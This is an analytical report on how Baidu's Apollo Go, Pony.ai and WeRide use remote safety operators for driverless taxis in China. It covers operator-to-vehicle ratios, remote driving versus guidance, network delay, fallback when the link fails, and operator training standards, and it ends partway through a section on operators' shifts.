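# Remote safety operators and operator-to-vehicle ratios in Chinese robotaxi fleets

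## Driverless taxis in China and the people who watch them

A robotaxi is a taxi that a computer drives. In several Chinese cities, robotaxis carry paying passengers with no driver or other staff on board. Trained staff in remote centers, called remote safety operators (*yuancheng anquanyuan*), monitor the cars through a data link and intervene when one needs help. Chinese rules limit how many cars one operator may oversee, and a national guideline sets the limit at three.

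In August 2022 the Chinese internet company Baidu became the first operator in China with permits to charge for rides in cars with no staff inside. NBC Bay Area reported that the permits covered ten cars, split between suburban areas of Wuhan and Chongqing, and that Beijing still required an employee in the car. Every ride in mainland China on Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, has been driverless since February 2025, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxi service sets sights on global expansion*. The service gave 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, and its total had passed 20 million by February 2026, as Baidu (2026) reported with its annual results.

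### A ride and the staff behind it

An Apollo Go passenger orders a ride by phone, walks to a pick-up point and gets into a car with an empty driver's seat. On an uneventful trip, the passenger deals with no employee. A reporter who tried the service in Shanghai for the Thai news site springnews (2026) described the car steering, braking and parking by itself.

Passengers encounter the staff when something goes wrong. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) carries one passenger's account, taken from another Chinese outlet, of the evening of 31 March 2026. A system failure in Wuhan stopped at least 100 Apollo Go cars that evening, according to reports collected on the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. The passenger's car hesitated as it set off, turned a corner and stopped for good. An on-screen message said that the driving system had a fault and staff would arrive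 in about five minutes, and asked the passenger to stay inside with the seat belt fastened. Ten minutes later nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button on the ceiling. An agent answered after about ten seconds, asked about the trip, blamed the network, offered a refund and said the passenger could leave. The door button still worked, and the passenger got out and walked away.

That story involves two kinds of employee. The voice on the line was a customer service agent, who deals with passengers about the trip, the money and whether to stay in the car. The people on their way were ground support staff, whom the company sends out to a stopped or damaged car (they are called "grid safety operators" in a Chinese draft standard). The remote safety operator does not appear in the story, and a passenger may well never learn that there is one. Operators work at a remote cockpit, a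 workstation with screens and, at companies whose staff can drive from a distance, a steering wheel and pedals.

Some robotaxis still carry an in-vehicle safety operator, a trained person who can take over from the automated system and may sit in any seat. Companies use these operators mostly in cities where the company is new or where the permit requires one.

Companies differ in how much control they give a remote safety operator over the car. Suppose a delivery truck is blocking the only lane, and the car would have to cross a solid line to get around it. The car stops because it cannot determine whether the truck is about to move or whether crossing the line is allowed. Under *remote assistance*, an operator looks at the camera images, sees that the truck's driver has gone, and tells the car that it may pass. The operator may also suggest a path. The car's own system still steers, brakes,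 and checks for oncoming cyclists.

*Remote driving* means that the operator steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. For example, a car may meet a van in a narrow alley and have to back up twenty meters between parked scooters. Advice may not be enough, so an operator at a remote cockpit takes control, reverses the car into the street and hands control back. A *takeover* is the moment when control passes from the automated system to a person. Remote driving needs a good connection throughout, since the operator can only brake for what the video has already shown, whereas a car under remote assistance can wait out a gap in the signal. Baidu's operators can drive a car remotely. Its rival Pony.ai says that its staff only give guidance.

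### Levels of automation

Chinese regulators classify cars by a national standard, GB/T 40429, with levels from 0 to 5. Only levels 3, 4 and 5 matter here, and the key point in each is who has to respond when the automated system can no longer cope.

At level 3, or "conditionally automated", the car drives itself under set conditions, such as a motorway in dry weather, but a person in the car has to be ready to take over when the system asks, so the car does not have to handle every failure itself. A level 4, or "highly automated", car also drives itself only under set conditions, such as within a city district, during certain hours, or in any weather short of heavy snow, but under those conditions it has to handle its own failures. A level 5, or "fully automated", car would drive itself anywhere a competent person could drive. The robotaxis in this report are level 4 cars.

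When a failure prevents an automated car from continuing, the car should bring itself to a safe state called a *minimal risk condition*, such as a stop outside the traffic lane. Cars do not always achieve this. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless cars of the American company Waymo stopped where they were, which an industry insider cited by FintecDaily described as the cars' minimal risk strategy at work. Stopping keeps a car from hitting anyone, but its passenger may not be safe on an elevated road with traffic coming up behind.

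In theory, then, a level 4 car does not need a remote operator to stay safe. If the operator is away, the car should either keep driving or stop somewhere sensible. People who believe this see the operator mainly as a way to get stuck cars moving again, and think that one person can look after a great many of them. Skeptics see the operator as a second line of defense who has to be paying attention.

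### How to read a ratio

Chinese officials and companies express the load on remote staff as an operator-to-vehicle ratio, so 1:3 means one operator for three cars. A "looser" ratio, such as 1:20, has more cars per operator. Some companies reverse the order. On Pony AI's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), the chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, told investors that the "vehicle-to-staff ratio" of the ground support and remote assistance teams had improved significantly, meaning there were more cars per employee. He did not separate the two teams, which do different jobs.

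The operator-to-vehicle ratio determines how many remote operators a company needs. With 3,000 cars on the road at once, it needs 3,000 operators on duty at 1:1, 1,000 at 1:3 and 150 at 1:20. It must employ more people than these figures suggest, because operators work in shifts. A car that runs day and night needs 168 hours of oversight a week, which at 1:3 takes 56 hours of operator time. If each operator works 40 hours a week, a round-the-clock service at 1:3 employs about 1.4 remote operators per car, before holidays and sick leave.

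A ratio is also silent about how often the cars need help, and without that figure it is difficult to judge whether any particular number is safe. An operator who is reversing one car out of an alley is not watching the other two. Take an invented figure: each car needs a person's full attention 1 percent of the time, at moments unrelated to the other cars' troubles. The chance that at least two of an operator's *n* cars need help at the same moment is then

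1 − 0.99ⁿ − *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

If each car needs help 1 percent of the time, the chance that two or more need it at once is about 0.03 percent for an operator with three cars and about 1.7 percent for one with twenty. Companies argue, roughly, that better software lowers the 1 percent and so makes it tolerable to give each operator more cars. The weak point is the assumption that cars run into trouble independently. A cloudburst or network outage hits every car in a district at once, so an operator there gets calls for help from all of their cars, whether they have three or twenty.

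An operator-to-vehicle ratio may be a legal ceiling, the average over a shift, or a target that a manager has mentioned to investors. It may include only the cars on the road or all the cars that the company owns.

### Three companies

Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide come up throughout this report. Apollo Go is the largest robotaxi operator in China, and Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) lists the other two among its rivals.

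Apollo Go's fleet size is also the hardest to determine. Baidu reported in November 2026 that the service had reached 30 cities worldwide by October and had driven more than 390 million kilometers, about 34 million of them in the third quarter. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) repeats these figures. Baidu did not say how many cars it had. The last public figure is from May 2025, when Shanghai Metals Market's *Baidu's Apollo Go surpasses 11 million rides* put the worldwide fleet at over 1,000 driverless vehicles.

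That is almost certainly out of date. Apollo Go's 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025 average about 37,000 a day. FintecDaily gives 20 rides per car as the daily peak in Wuhan. At that pace everywhere, Apollo Go would have needed about 1,850 cars, and more at a slower pace. This is a rough estimate for late 2025, before the company suspended service in Wuhan, and the current fleet may be larger or smaller. The main Chinese cities have been Wuhan, where the service area covered 3,000 square kilometers, Beijing, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Growth is currently fastest in Shenzhen, where driverless orders rose about 170 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

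In August 2026, Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, told investors that the robotaxi fleet had grown to 2,000. On the same call, the finance chief spoke of about 2,000 vehicles "produced", a figure that may include finished cars not yet carrying passengers. By 30 September the fleet stood at 2,768, according to the company's third-quarter results, Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026), and the target for the end of the year is 3,500. Pony.ai operates in China's four biggest cities: Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Its connected service area in Guangzhou now exceeds 1,000 square kilometers, and it has begun to deploy cars in Hangzhou, Chongqing and the Hengqin district of Zhuhai.

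WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 2,300 robotaxis on 31 October 2026. The company also gives a total of about 4,100, which includes other level 4 vehicles such as buses and street sweepers. About 600 of the robotaxis are in the Middle East, which leaves at most about 1,700 for China and everywhere else. WeRide's main Chinese city is Guangzhou, where the service covers all of the Tianhe and Haizhu districts and the core of Huangpu. Chinese limits on remote operators apply to the cars in China, so the worldwide fleet total overstates how many cars are subject to them.

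### Permits

City governments decide which robotaxis may run on their streets, under rules from three national ministries: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security (which is in charge of the police), and the Ministry of Transport.

A company starts with road testing, in which its cars drive on public roads that the city has opened for testing but do not yet serve the public. If that goes well, it can apply for the "demonstration application" stage, in which cars may carry passengers on set roads. Ordinary commercial service comes last. The names are confusing in practice because cities have added stages in between, with titles like "demonstration operation" and "commercial pilot". Pony.ai charges fares in central Guangzhou under a demonstration operation license from April 2026, so a "demonstration" permit does not mean that rides are free.

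Companies gain approval in stages. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis of Apollo Go's business, separately lists permission to run without staff on board, the extent of open roads, the right to charge and the approval of additional cars, each of which changes what a robotaxi can earn in a city. A company may have one of these without another. In 2022, for example, a suburban district of Beijing let Baidu and Pony.ai run cars with an empty driver's seat but still required an employee to ride along.

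Companies can also return to an earlier stage of approval. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that passengers could again call Apollo Go cars in three districts of Wuhan in August 2026. But 虎嗅网 reported that in November local officials were telling residents that the service was doing road tests in one of those districts, to prepare for a return to commercial pilot operation in batches. These accounts do not fully agree, though some cars may have taken passengers while the service was still formally a test. The trouble in Wuhan also caused delays in other cities. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, described a suspension of robotaxi authorization in China that lasted several months and had ended by July.

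Chinese cities require remote oversight at every stage where no employee is in the car. Without an employee on board, nobody is there to grab the wheel, so the city wants someone else in that role. But each remote operator a company has to employ reduces what it saves by taking the employee out of the car. How much human oversight do the Chinese rules require, and what does it achieve when a car is in trouble?

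## How remote staff take over or guide a car at Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide

Baidu is the only one of the three companies known to give its remote safety operators full control, so that a person in an office can steer a car with passengers in it. Baidu has demonstrated the procedure publicly, mostly in 2020 and 2021 and at its own events. The cars have changed since then, and the procedure may have changed too, so the older accounts are more reliable as evidence of what Baidu intended than of how operators ordinarily work in 2026.

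### Baidu's demonstration in 2020

On 15 September 2020, Chinese state television broadcast a ride in a Baidu car with an empty driver's seat. The passengers were a news anchor, Bao Xiaofeng, and Li Zhenyu, the Baidu vice president who ran the driving business. The route went through Shougang Park, a former steelworks in Beijing.

Huanqiu (2020), a Chinese news site, reported that when the car came to a temporary traffic control, Bao tapped a button on the rear-seat screen, which sent a request to a remote cockpit in the television studio, next to Baidu's founder, Robin Li. An operator there watched the car's surroundings on a group of screens and drove it with a steering wheel, a gear lever and pedals. Once the car was clear, the operator restarted the automated system and the car went on by itself. The operator had control for several minutes, according to *Baidu's Apollo gets green light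 to test AD cars in Beijing*, a December 2020 newspaper report by Che Pan.

The broadcast demonstration showed that Baidu could drive a car over a mobile network and hand control back without anyone touching the car. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Baidu chose the place and the moment. A passenger also requested the help, so the demonstration didn't test whether the car's own system could detect that it needed help, which is a difficult part of the job.

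Three months later, Beijing allowed Baidu to test five cars in set areas of the city with no safety driver on board. Five remote operators stood by, one for each car.

### One takeover, step by step

Baidu has repeatedly given road closures, traffic controls and badly parked vehicles as reasons for driving its Apollo Go cars remotely.

The process can start in three ways. The passenger can press for help, as Bao did, or the car's system can send a request. Baidu mentioned both in its release on the 2020 event, which China Internet Watch (2022) reproduces. The remote center can also act first. GSMA's *Outlook on China 5G Automotive Application* (2025), a report from the mobile operators' trade body with contributions from Baidu, defines "remote takeover" to include cases where the cloud platform detects a problem with the vehicle.

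The request then has to reach a free operator. The 2020 broadcast involved only one car and one cockpit, so this was trivial. By October 2021 Baidu had a system for fleets. *Apollo Moon* (2021), an article from the Chinese car news site 42HOW, says that the car identifies and reports a problem and a dispatch system in the cloud assigns it to a cockpit. 42HOW's *Three unmanned vehicles and 5G cloud driving have been launched together* says that Baidu also sorts the cases by safety level, presumably so that urgent cases don't wait behind minor ones.

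At the closed street, the operator takes control, but other events may call for a different response. The China Academy of Transportation Sciences (2025), a research institute under the transport ministry, describes the options in its notes to a draft standard for remote safety operators. Under the draft, the operator reports an abnormal event and then, depending on its grade, takes manual control, pulls the car over or works with staff at the scene. An employee of an Apollo Go company drafted the chapter on what operators do during a shift, so the list probably resembles Baidu's practice.

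What the operator sees is only partly known. The 2020 cockpit gave a view all around the car. By about 2024, each Apollo Go car had 12 cameras and 8 lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light), according to the Mobile World Live press release *Apollo Go robotaxis give travel experiences a lift* (2024), but an operator's screens may show only some of the data from these sensors.

*Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a trial in which a remote driver controlled a car in Hungary from another city. The driver had live video, raw lidar data, the car's speed and steering angle, and the positions of obstacles. Someone in the car could feel a bump or a slope and look over a shoulder, but a remote driver has to get all of this information from a display.

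The operator now drives the car with the cockpit's wheel and pedals. The mobile network carries the operator's commands to the car, which steers, brakes or accelerates accordingly. A Baidu engineer told 42HOW that the cockpit hardware is the same for every vehicle model but that Baidu adapts the software. The engineer also said that each type of vehicle feels different to drive remotely.

Baidu's accounts from 2020 and 2021 do not cover the moment when the remote operator takes over, including whether the car must be stopped. At the closed street, the car has already stopped, so the operator has time to look around before touching the controls. Taking over at speed would be much harder because the operator would have to make sense of an unfamiliar scene while the car was moving through it.

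Once the car is past the closure, the operator restarts the automated system and hands control back. *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分*, a draft standard for closed-site tests from Beijing's market regulator (北京市市场监督管理局), requires the automated system to give up driving promptly when an operator intervenes and forbids it to resume by itself. If the system could resume by itself, it might plot a new route partway through the operator's detour and start following it while the operator was still steering.

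### Video, commands and delay

Remote driving sends video from the car to the cockpit and commands back to the car. Uploads from the car need close to 100 megabits per second, according to the Apollo Go press release. Commands need only about 0.3 megabits per second, according to industry requirements that *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) cites from the 5G Automotive Association, a group of car and telecommunications companies. A busy network is therefore most likely to disrupt the video.

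The upload figure is hard to reconcile with the daily total of 100 gigabytes per car given in the same release. At 100 megabits per second, a car would send that much in a little over two hours. Spread over 24 hours, it comes to about 9 megabits per second. Perhaps the cars send their best video only when an operator needs it, and a lower-bandwidth stream the rest of the time. Or the numbers may be imprecise, since the release was promoting a faster generation of mobile networks and high data use helped make the case for it.

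Delay has two parts as well: the time that the picture takes to reach the operator, and the time that the command takes to reach the car and have an effect. The published figures do not all measure the same thing:

| Source | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile World Live, on Apollo Go | Below 50 milliseconds, "end-to-end" | Stated requirement |
| *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* | 100 milliseconds for sensor data and 20 for commands | Industry requirement |
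| *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* | About 30 milliseconds for the round trip over the network, and about 120 with software and actuators | Average in a trial |

Only the Hungarian figures are measurements, and they come from a trial unrelated to Baidu's fleet. In that trial, the network accounted for only about a quarter of the total delay, and the rest came from the software and the machinery that moves the wheel and brakes. Baidu's 50 milliseconds is a very demanding target if it covers everything from camera to brake. If it covers only the network, the Hungarian trial met it easily, but on a 5G network set up for a single site, whereas a car in Wuhan at rush hour may have to share the network with the public's phones.

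At 60 km/h, a car travels almost 17 meters per second. A delay of 50 milliseconds adds about 0.8 meters to its stopping distance, and 120 milliseconds adds 2 meters. A one-second reaction time adds nearly 17 meters, whether the driver is remote or in the car. On these numbers, a steady delay is not the main danger. The researchers in Hungary judged 120 milliseconds good enough for ordinary city speeds.

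A link that usually works well but sometimes freezes is a much bigger problem. If the video freezes for two seconds, the car travels 33 meters at 60 km/h, or less than 3 meters at 5 km/h, while the operator looks at an old image. This is a strong reason to keep remote driving slow, but neither Baidu's 2020 release nor 42HOW's reports mention a speed limit for it.

A second mobile link would also help. GSMA describes equipment that switches between 4G and 5G to keep a connection when one network drops out. Its examples are emergency calls and owners controlling their car's windows or air conditioning by phone, and its entry on remote takeover mentions no backup. Apollo Go advertises ten layers of safety redundancy on its safety page, *People want safer, accident-free urban mobility*, but does not list them there, so it is unclear whether a second mobile link is one of them.

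### When the link fails or nobody answers

Baidu's clearest public explanation of what happens when the remote connection fails is from 2021. A Baidu engineer told 42HOW that if an unstable network creates a safety risk, the car's automated system takes emergency action, such as stopping. Baidu also described software that continuously monitors the remote cockpit, the network and the car, and responds according to how serious a fault is.

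This is the right kind of design, but the engineer did not say how long a gap the car tolerates before it acts, or whether it stops in its lane or pulls over first. Baidu's later material is not much more specific. Helen Pan, who heads Baidu's American driving business, refers to "six-layer minimal risk conditions" in the slides for *Reimagining Mobility*, which are undated but probably from 2025. The slides do not explain the layers, which could be a graded set of responses, from pulling over at the next safe place to braking on the spot.

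A car's request for help can go unanswered even when the connection works perfectly, because every operator may be busy. The engineer's answer covers network problems but not this one. If the car has already stopped in a quiet street, the wait delays the passenger and anyone behind, but if it is halfway across a junction, the wait is dangerous.

The Beijing draft standard tests how a car handles faults in its cameras, radar, lidar, electronic steering and braking controls, and power supply. The company taking the test triggers each fault at 30 and at 60 km/h with an obstacle ahead, and the test staff record when and how it was triggered. A safety operator in the car may act as the backup, but a car without one must stop using its own redundant systems. A remote operator therefore does not count as a backup, at least for these faults.

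The test's five faults do not include loss of the mobile link, and a car passes if it comes to a steady stop without hitting anything, even if it stops in the middle of a lane.

### Smith's rides in Wuhan

When Apollo Go's system needs help, a remote driver in Baidu's Wuhan support center steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle using controls like those in a car, according to Bryant Walker Smith's *Comparing Robotaxis*. Smith, an American law professor who studies automated driving, took several Apollo Go rides in Wuhan in early 2025 and compared them with Waymo rides in San Francisco.

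Smith could not tell whether or when this happened during the rides, but in several episodes both the traffic and the driving style suggested a person at the controls. Usually the car drove like a stereotypically cautious human. It hesitated where other drivers would have gone, left gaps that they cut into, and never exceeded 72 km/h on freeways with a limit of 80. In the suspicious episodes it drove more assertively, and the steering wheel turned more gradually.

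In one of these episodes, the car got stuck between two streams of merging vehicles on a congested freeway, and Smith suspects that a remote driver eventually rescued it. Another time, the car stopped abruptly near an exit ramp, and a recorded voice said the emergency brake had engaged and warned Smith not to get out. Smith does not attribute that stop to a remote driver, and its cause is unknown.

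This is weak evidence, because an automated system may also drive differently in heavy traffic, and someone looking for a remote driver will tend to notice changes of style. Only Baidu's logs could confirm whether a remote operator was driving. But if Smith is right about the freeway, remote driving in Wuhan went beyond backing cars out of alleys. An operator who frees a car from between two merging streams has to find a gap in moving traffic, where a frozen picture would do the most harm.

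### Is a car with a remote driver level 3 or level 4?

Baidu classifies its system as level 4. Smith points out that this label depends on what the car would do if a remote driver failed to drive when the system requested it, and that passengers cannot see this.

Smith argues that an Apollo Go car is level 4 if it can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. It is arguably level 3 if it would be in an unreasonably dangerous position, or heading for one, while it waited for the remote driver. The car depends on a standby driver just as much when that person sits in an office rather than in the driver's seat.

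Smith makes a conditional argument and does not claim that Apollo Go's cars are level 3. Having a remote driver is not enough to make a car level 3. A car might stop safely every time and use the remote driver only to get moving again. In that case, the car's own system provides the safety and the remote driver saves time. The deciding factor is the interval between the car's request for help and the remote driver's response.

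The engineer's 2021 remark partly supports Baidu's label, because a car that stops by itself when the network fails does not need an operator to stop it. But the label also depends on where the car is allowed to stop. Smith notes that the standard example of a minimal risk condition has always been a stop on the shoulder or somewhere else outside the traffic lanes, and complains that the concept has become "rather hopelessly confused". An Apollo Go car that halts in the fast lane meets the standard only if any stop will do. If the car must first get out of the way, the remote driver who moves it is doing a safety job.

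Smith applies the same test to Waymo, whose remote staff advise the car but do not drive it in real time. If a Waymo car pauses in an active lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not, it too is arguably level 3. The argument therefore also applies to cars that remote staff never drive, because a car can depend on their advice alone.

Losing the link is harder to handle when an operator is already driving the car, a case Smith does not discuss. In its 2020 release, Baidu calls this the "non-autonomous driving mode" and makes the trained operator responsible for the safety of passengers and pedestrians. If the link fails in this mode, the car's system has to take over partway through a maneuver it did not plan, perhaps with the car half turned across two lanes. Stopping may still be the best choice, but the car could end up in a worse place than if it had never moved.

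Staffing also depends on whether a car can stop safely and wait for an operator or needs one within seconds to stay safe.

### Pony.ai's guidance-only design

In May 2026, Pony.ai's technology chief, Tiancheng Lou, described a different arrangement on the company's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). He said that remote assistants provide only "high-level guidance" and "do not control the car", and that the onboard model is responsible for avoiding collisions. He concluded that an assistant cannot cause an accident through a wrong input or network delay.

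Delay is probably more dangerous in remote driving than in remote assistance. Suppose a remote assistant tells a car that it may pass a parked truck, but the message arrives a second late and a cyclist has appeared in the meantime. The car's own sensors detect the cyclist, so the car waits. A remote driver whose picture was a second old might already have steered into the gap. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* draws the same distinction in milder terms: remote control can be extremely sensitive to delay, while remote assistance has slightly looser requirements.

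Lou's claim about wrong inputs is less convincing. A car requests guidance when its own system cannot resolve the scene. If the system cannot tell whether a sheet of water is a puddle or a flooded underpass, and the assistant wrongly approves driving through it, the car loses its reason to stay stopped. Pony.ai's cars have water sensors for this case, which Lou mentioned. But in general, the onboard system can reject bad advice only when it detects the danger by itself. "Cannot" is therefore too strong, although guidance does make a human error much less likely to end in a crash.

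Lou presented the design partly as a defense against cyberattacks, where its advantage is clearer. If operators can drive a car remotely, an intruder who gained access to the channel carrying their steering commands could steer the car too. A guidance channel carries suggestions that the car's system still has to check. The Beijing draft standard addresses this risk through encryption, requiring a secured channel between car and cloud and a check that nobody has altered the data.

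Without remote driving, the car has to manage more by itself. According to Lou, Pony.ai's cars drive normally with no network or satellite positioning signal, and if a component fails, they keep going, choose a safe spot and pull over. Lou said the public would not accept a car that "simply stops dead on a high-speed road to wait for rescue". Lou named no competitor, but was speaking less than two months after the Apollo Go failure in Wuhan.

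If a Pony.ai car really can drive without a network, losing the connection has little effect on a normal trip. A car that loses the connection when it needs guidance, however, can still drive but cannot work out how to handle the scene in front of it. Lou did not discuss this case. Presumably the car waits or looks for another way around.

Guidance also works only if the car's automated system can act on it. If the route-planning software crashed, a remote assistant could not move the car, whereas an operator with a wheel and pedals might, as long as the link, steering and brakes still worked. Pony.ai relies on redundant hardware and software to make such failures rare, and on ground support staff who, Lou said, reach a car within minutes. When traffic is building up in a narrow street, that is slower than help from a remote driver who answers at once, though much faster than waiting for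 one who doesn't.

The only source for all of this is the company's own description to investors. Lou gave no example of guidance and did not say how often cars need it. The statement describes the system as of May 2026 and does not establish whether Pony.ai's remote staff could drive cars in earlier years.

### What Chinese permit tests expect

Guidance-only operation is hard to reconcile with Chinese rules, which have tended to treat the remote operator as a safety driver who works outside the car. The first national test rules, in 2018, required a safety driver in the car who was ready to take over at any time. When Beijing revised its own rules in late 2020, it gave companies more scope to replace that driver with a remote one, as Che Pan reported, but the remote driver was still expected to be able to take over.

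The Beijing draft for closed-site tests explicitly requires a car to be able to switch between automated and manual driving if it is tested with a safety operator on board, and between automated and *remote driving* if it is tested without one. Under a literal reading, a company whose remote staff never control the car would fail the tests without an operator on board.

The individual tests are more flexible. In one, the tester calls for a stop at a random moment while the car is traveling at 60 km/h. The operator may send a stop command or drive the car remotely. Within three seconds, the car must switch on its right indicator and begin to slow. It must then stop in the right-hand lane without braking hard. Sending a stop command is not remote driving, so Pony.ai's method could pass.

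Another test places the car less than a meter behind a parked vehicle, too close to steer around it. The car has to reverse, pull out and get past it within 30 seconds of finishing the reverse. It may do so with remote assistance or by itself.

Pony.ai helped to write these rules. The Beijing government's notes to the draft, *《智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分：乘用车》北京市地方标准编制说明*, list Beijing companies belonging to Pony.ai, Baidu and WeRide among the drafting and cooperating bodies. Pony.ai's statement and the requirement could both hold if the company has a remote driving mode that it uses in tests but not in passenger service, or if testers accept a stop command as enough of a takeover. The clause may also describe an expectation that the city has not enforced. The document is a draft of a recommended standard, which is weaker than a binding rule.

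The draft standard for remote safety operators is consistent with the Beijing one. It describes the operator's console as a device for monitoring and *controlling* cars, and includes manual takeover among the responses to an abnormal event. The drafters surveyed Baidu, Pony.ai, WeRide and the ride-hailing company Didi about their remote operators, and their notes record no major disagreement. However, that was before the public consultation, and the survey questions were more about the operators' role, hiring and training than about the controls.

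Lou's account therefore plausibly describes daily practice, but it does not show that Pony.ai's cars cannot accept remote control. A company can choose never to use a function that it had to install to pass a permit test. The difference hardly matters to passengers, but it matters a lot for Lou's claim about cyberattacks, because an attacker could still target an unused control channel unless the company disables it.

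### WeRide

Much less is clear about WeRide. It appears to employ remote safety operators, since it had practical experience of the job to share when it was surveyed for the operator standard in 2024 and early 2025. Its Beijing company also took part in the work on the closed-site tests, which require a remote driving mode.

Neither fact shows what a WeRide operator can do in ordinary service. Baidu and Pony.ai both took part in the same work, but they describe nearly opposite systems. A WeRide operator may have a wheel and pedals, a screen for suggesting a path, or both.

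### The three systems side by side

In the table, "undisclosed" means that Baidu or Pony.ai did not give this detail in its own descriptions of the system. "Not established" is used for details about WeRide that remain open but may well be in its prospectus or annual reports.

| | Baidu (Apollo Go) | Pony.ai | WeRide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the car's motion when remote staff step in? | The remote safety operator, with a steering wheel and pedals | The car's own system, with guidance from a remote assistant | Not established |
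| Who avoids collisions at that point? | The operator. Whether the car's own emergency braking stays active is undisclosed. | The car's own system | Not established |
| What happens when the link is lost? | The car's system takes emergency action, such as stopping, according to an engineer in 2021. How soon it acts and where it stops are undisclosed. | The car drives on normally, according to Lou. What it does if it was waiting for guidance is undisclosed. | Not established |
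| What happens when nobody answers? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Not established |

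## Who the remote safety operators are and what they must do

Many of Baidu's safety operators in Wuhan previously worked in driving-related jobs. Sixth Tone's *On the Go*, an undated article probably from 2024, lists former driving instructors, driving examiners, ride-hailing drivers, vehicle quality inspectors and members of the armed forces. Some operators ride in cars that are still being tested, while others remotely monitor cars in service.

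Wang Juan, 43, had tested vehicles at a Sino-French carmaker for 20 years before taking voluntary redundancy. She got the job at Apollo Go on her second interview attempt, without knowing whether she would be sitting in a car or an office. Li Cheng, 34, joined in June 2022. He had been a driving examiner, then a stay-at-home father, then a ride-hailing driver. He found examining more nerve-racking than robotaxis because a panicked student might hit the wrong pedal.

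Li is also the best source on pay. As a ride-hailing driver, he worked eight to twelve hours a day and kept 200 to 300 yuan a day after fuel. He told the reporter that he earned roughly the same at Apollo Go, with insurance, a steadier job and free time after work. At 22 working days a month, his pay there would be about 4,400 to 6,600 yuan.

Wang and Li both worked inside cars, so their pay is only indirect evidence of what remote operators earn. If remote operators are paid similarly, a round-the-clock service at 1:3, which needs about 1.4 operators per car, would cost roughly 6,200 to 9,200 yuan per car each month in remote operators' pay. At 1:20, it would cost roughly 900 to 1,400 yuan. The wage is modest, but a company with thousands of cars has a strong reason to want more cars per operator.

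### License, training and tests

A remote safety operator in China needs an ordinary driving license and usually three years of driving experience. Both main competency standards for the job include these requirements. The industry alliance C-ITS published the older one, *Technical qualification and evaluation method for autonomous vehicle road test and demonstration application safety officer* (2023), which Baidu's Beijing company helped draft. The China Road Traffic Safety Association issued the newer one, T/CTS 15-2025, on 5 September 2025. Its drafters include the Ministry of Public Security's road safety research center, the Wuhan traffic police and Baidu.

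Both are association standards. Companies follow such standards voluntarily unless a regulator makes them a condition of a permit.

| For remote staff | C-ITS, 2023 | T/CTS 15-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| License | For the type of vehicle, with at least three years' experience of driving it | For the type of vehicle, with at least three years' driving experience |
| Driving record | No drink-driving or drug record, no blame for a crash that killed or seriously injured someone, no serious traffic offense in the past year | No separate rule |
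| Training | At least 72 class hours before starting and 20 a year afterwards | Topics but no minimum hours |
| Theory test | Pass mark 90 out of 100 | Pass mark 90 out of 100, normally in 40 minutes |
| Heaviest topics in the theory test | Network security, and the rules for road testing and demonstration (30 percent each) | Emergency handling (40 percent) |
| Practical skill in taking over a car | Required | Optional |

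The 72 class hours amount to about nine working days if a class hour is a full hour. In 2020 Baidu gave a much higher figure of 1,000 hours of remote driving practice for its operators. If that means hours per person, it is about 25 weeks of full-time work. Baidu was then preparing to test a handful of cars, each with its own remote operator, and could train a few people at length, so the figure is not good evidence of how it trains operators for a much larger fleet in 2026.

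The practical test in the C-ITS standard gives 40 points for ordinary driving, 40 for handling information and 20 for remote operation. The pass mark is 80, and the standard sets no minimum score for any part. On paper, a candidate with full marks on the other two parts could score nothing on remote operation and still qualify as a remote operator. An examiner would presumably fail such a candidate, but the weights are closer to those of a test for drivers who also have to learn to use a console.

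T/CTS 15-2025 puts less emphasis on driving than the 2023 version of the standard did. Remote staff train mainly on a "remote safety assurance platform", and they must show that they can monitor cars, operate the platform and respond to warnings, takeover requests and emergencies. Training in ordinary maneuvers such as overtaking and reversing is optional for them, and so is practice in taking control of the car, but the theory they must learn includes the methods and rules for a takeover. The 2023 version defined a "remote driving console", a term the revisers replaced with the platform.

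The revisers may have wanted a standard that would also fit companies whose remote staff never drive. Pony.ai could train its staff to this standard without giving them a steering wheel. The change doesn't reject remote driving, since the definition of the platform includes remote control of the vehicle. But a Baidu operator can meet the newest standard without having shown that they can drive a car remotely. Any assurance that they can has to come from Baidu's own training or from the city that issues the permit.

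Remote operators must also learn emergency handling and escape for a car that has rolled over, caught fire or gone into water. Although they work in an office, they may need this training to tell a passenger how to get out. First aid training is optional for them but required for ground support staff.

Neither standard limits how long an operator may sit at the screens, even though attention easily drifts when watching several cars that rarely need help. By contrast, a person driving an ordinary car in China must rest for at least 20 minutes after four hours at the wheel.

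### A shift, from the alcohol test to sign-off

The most detailed account of the job is in the notes to the draft operating standard of January 2025. The China Academy of Transportation Sciences led the drafting, joined by an Apollo Go company, a Didi affiliate, a center under the Wuhan transport bureau, a Wuhan company that manages tests of connected cars, and a transport agency from Shandong province. The drafters wrote that the operating rules for remote safety operators were not yet clear, and that this was a huge obstacle to hiring and to commercial service. They judged companies' internal rules incomplete and unsystematic.

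By then Apollo Go had been charging for rides in driverless cars for more than two years. In that time, each company had largely decided for itself what its operators did during a shift.
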